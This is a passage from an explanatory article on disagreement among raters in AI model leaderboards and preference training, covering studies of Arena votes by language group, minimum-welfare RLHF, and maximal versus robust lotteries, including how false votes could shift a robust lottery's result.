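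*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends collecting richer feedback and modelling disagreement explicitly, so that attackers cannot exploit an average. In this example, a developer could ask the raters why they chose the longer answer, or learn separate preferences for people who want short answers and people who want long ones.

### Disagreement behind a single ranking

In May 2026, Moondra and colleagues argued that Arena's single ranking hides large differences between groups of voters. They fitted separate rankings for languages and language families. Across the families, the overall top five models were on average 5 to 14 places away from their overall ranks. Grok-4, third overall, came last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic.

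Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out because other voters chose the opposite model in the same pair. But the same share would cancel if everyone had the same tastes and the better model won 64% of the time. They also found five rankings that together covered over 96% of votes at a chosen error level, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it well, so a ranking and its reverse could together score highly even if people voted at random. Some groups had only 50 votes, or about two comparisons per model, so chance could produce large differences between the groups' rankings.

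Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, also found differences between languages in Arena votes. Non-English groups strongly preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4 Thinking, which was stronger overall. For the five most divided pairs of models, two language groups picked at random disagreed about which model was better 42% to 47% of the time. Chance may explain part of this disagreement, because closely matched models easily change order in small samples.

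When raters disagree, a model trained on everyone's labels can also leave some people worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Some of them did worse under standard RLHF than if the model had picked between the answers at random. The same was true when the model maximised average welfare or followed a randomly chosen rater.

The researchers then set a minimum welfare level for every person, which reduced average welfare. The calculation enforces this minimum by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. As with MaxMin-RLHF, people might therefore gain by exaggerating how badly an answer serves them.

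### Maximal and robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a *lottery*, which gives each model a probability of being selected. A *maximal lottery* sets these probabilities so that the selected model wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any opponent. If one model beats all the others, it gets 100%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each gets a third.

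Copies of a model can only share that model's probability, so they don't change the probabilities of other models. In the earlier example where a weak model C lifted B above A, the lottery would always choose A, because A beats both B and C.

A maximal lottery still pools all the votes, so it can overlook a minority. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two groups. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, each with 80% of the votes. Spanish speakers vote the same way, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also with 80% of the votes. If most voters speak English, the maximal lottery always chooses model 1, even though it wins only 20% of its comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers.

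Their *robust lottery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead maximises the worst result over mixtures of the groups. A setting ρ limits how much weight can move between groups. At ρ = 0, the robust lottery is the ordinary maximal lottery, while at ρ = 1 any group can receive all the weight. In the example, the robust lottery at ρ = 1 chooses model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third.

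| | Lowest win rate, English speakers | Lowest win rate, Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% |
| Robust lottery, ρ = 1 | 40% | 40% |

When Khalaf and colleagues divided Arena votes into four groups by language, the maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery chose among four models. On held-out votes, a higher ρ improved results for the worst-served groups and slightly worsened them for the best-served ones. This suggests that at least some of the disagreement is real.

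Robust lotteries guard against changes in the mix of raters and prompts, but not against false votes, because they treat each group's votes as genuine. At high values of ρ, they can make an attack easier. Suppose Spanish speakers agree with English speakers and cast 1% of the votes. They prefer model 1 to model 3 by 80 votes to 20, but an attacker adds 300 false votes for model 3 to their group, which makes the result 80 to 320. The maximal lottery still always chooses model 1, because the English votes far outnumber the false ones. The robust lottery at ρ = 1 moves a third of its probability to model 2.

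With ρ = 0.1, Spanish speakers could receive only slightly more than 11% of the weight, and the attack would have no effect. But the same setting would not help Spanish speakers if they really did prefer model 3.

The definition of a robust lottery also allows for other kinds of uncertainty. An operator could consider every set of win rates that a given number of false votes might have produced, and choose the lottery with the best worst case across those sets. Khalaf and colleagues tested only changes in the mix of groups.
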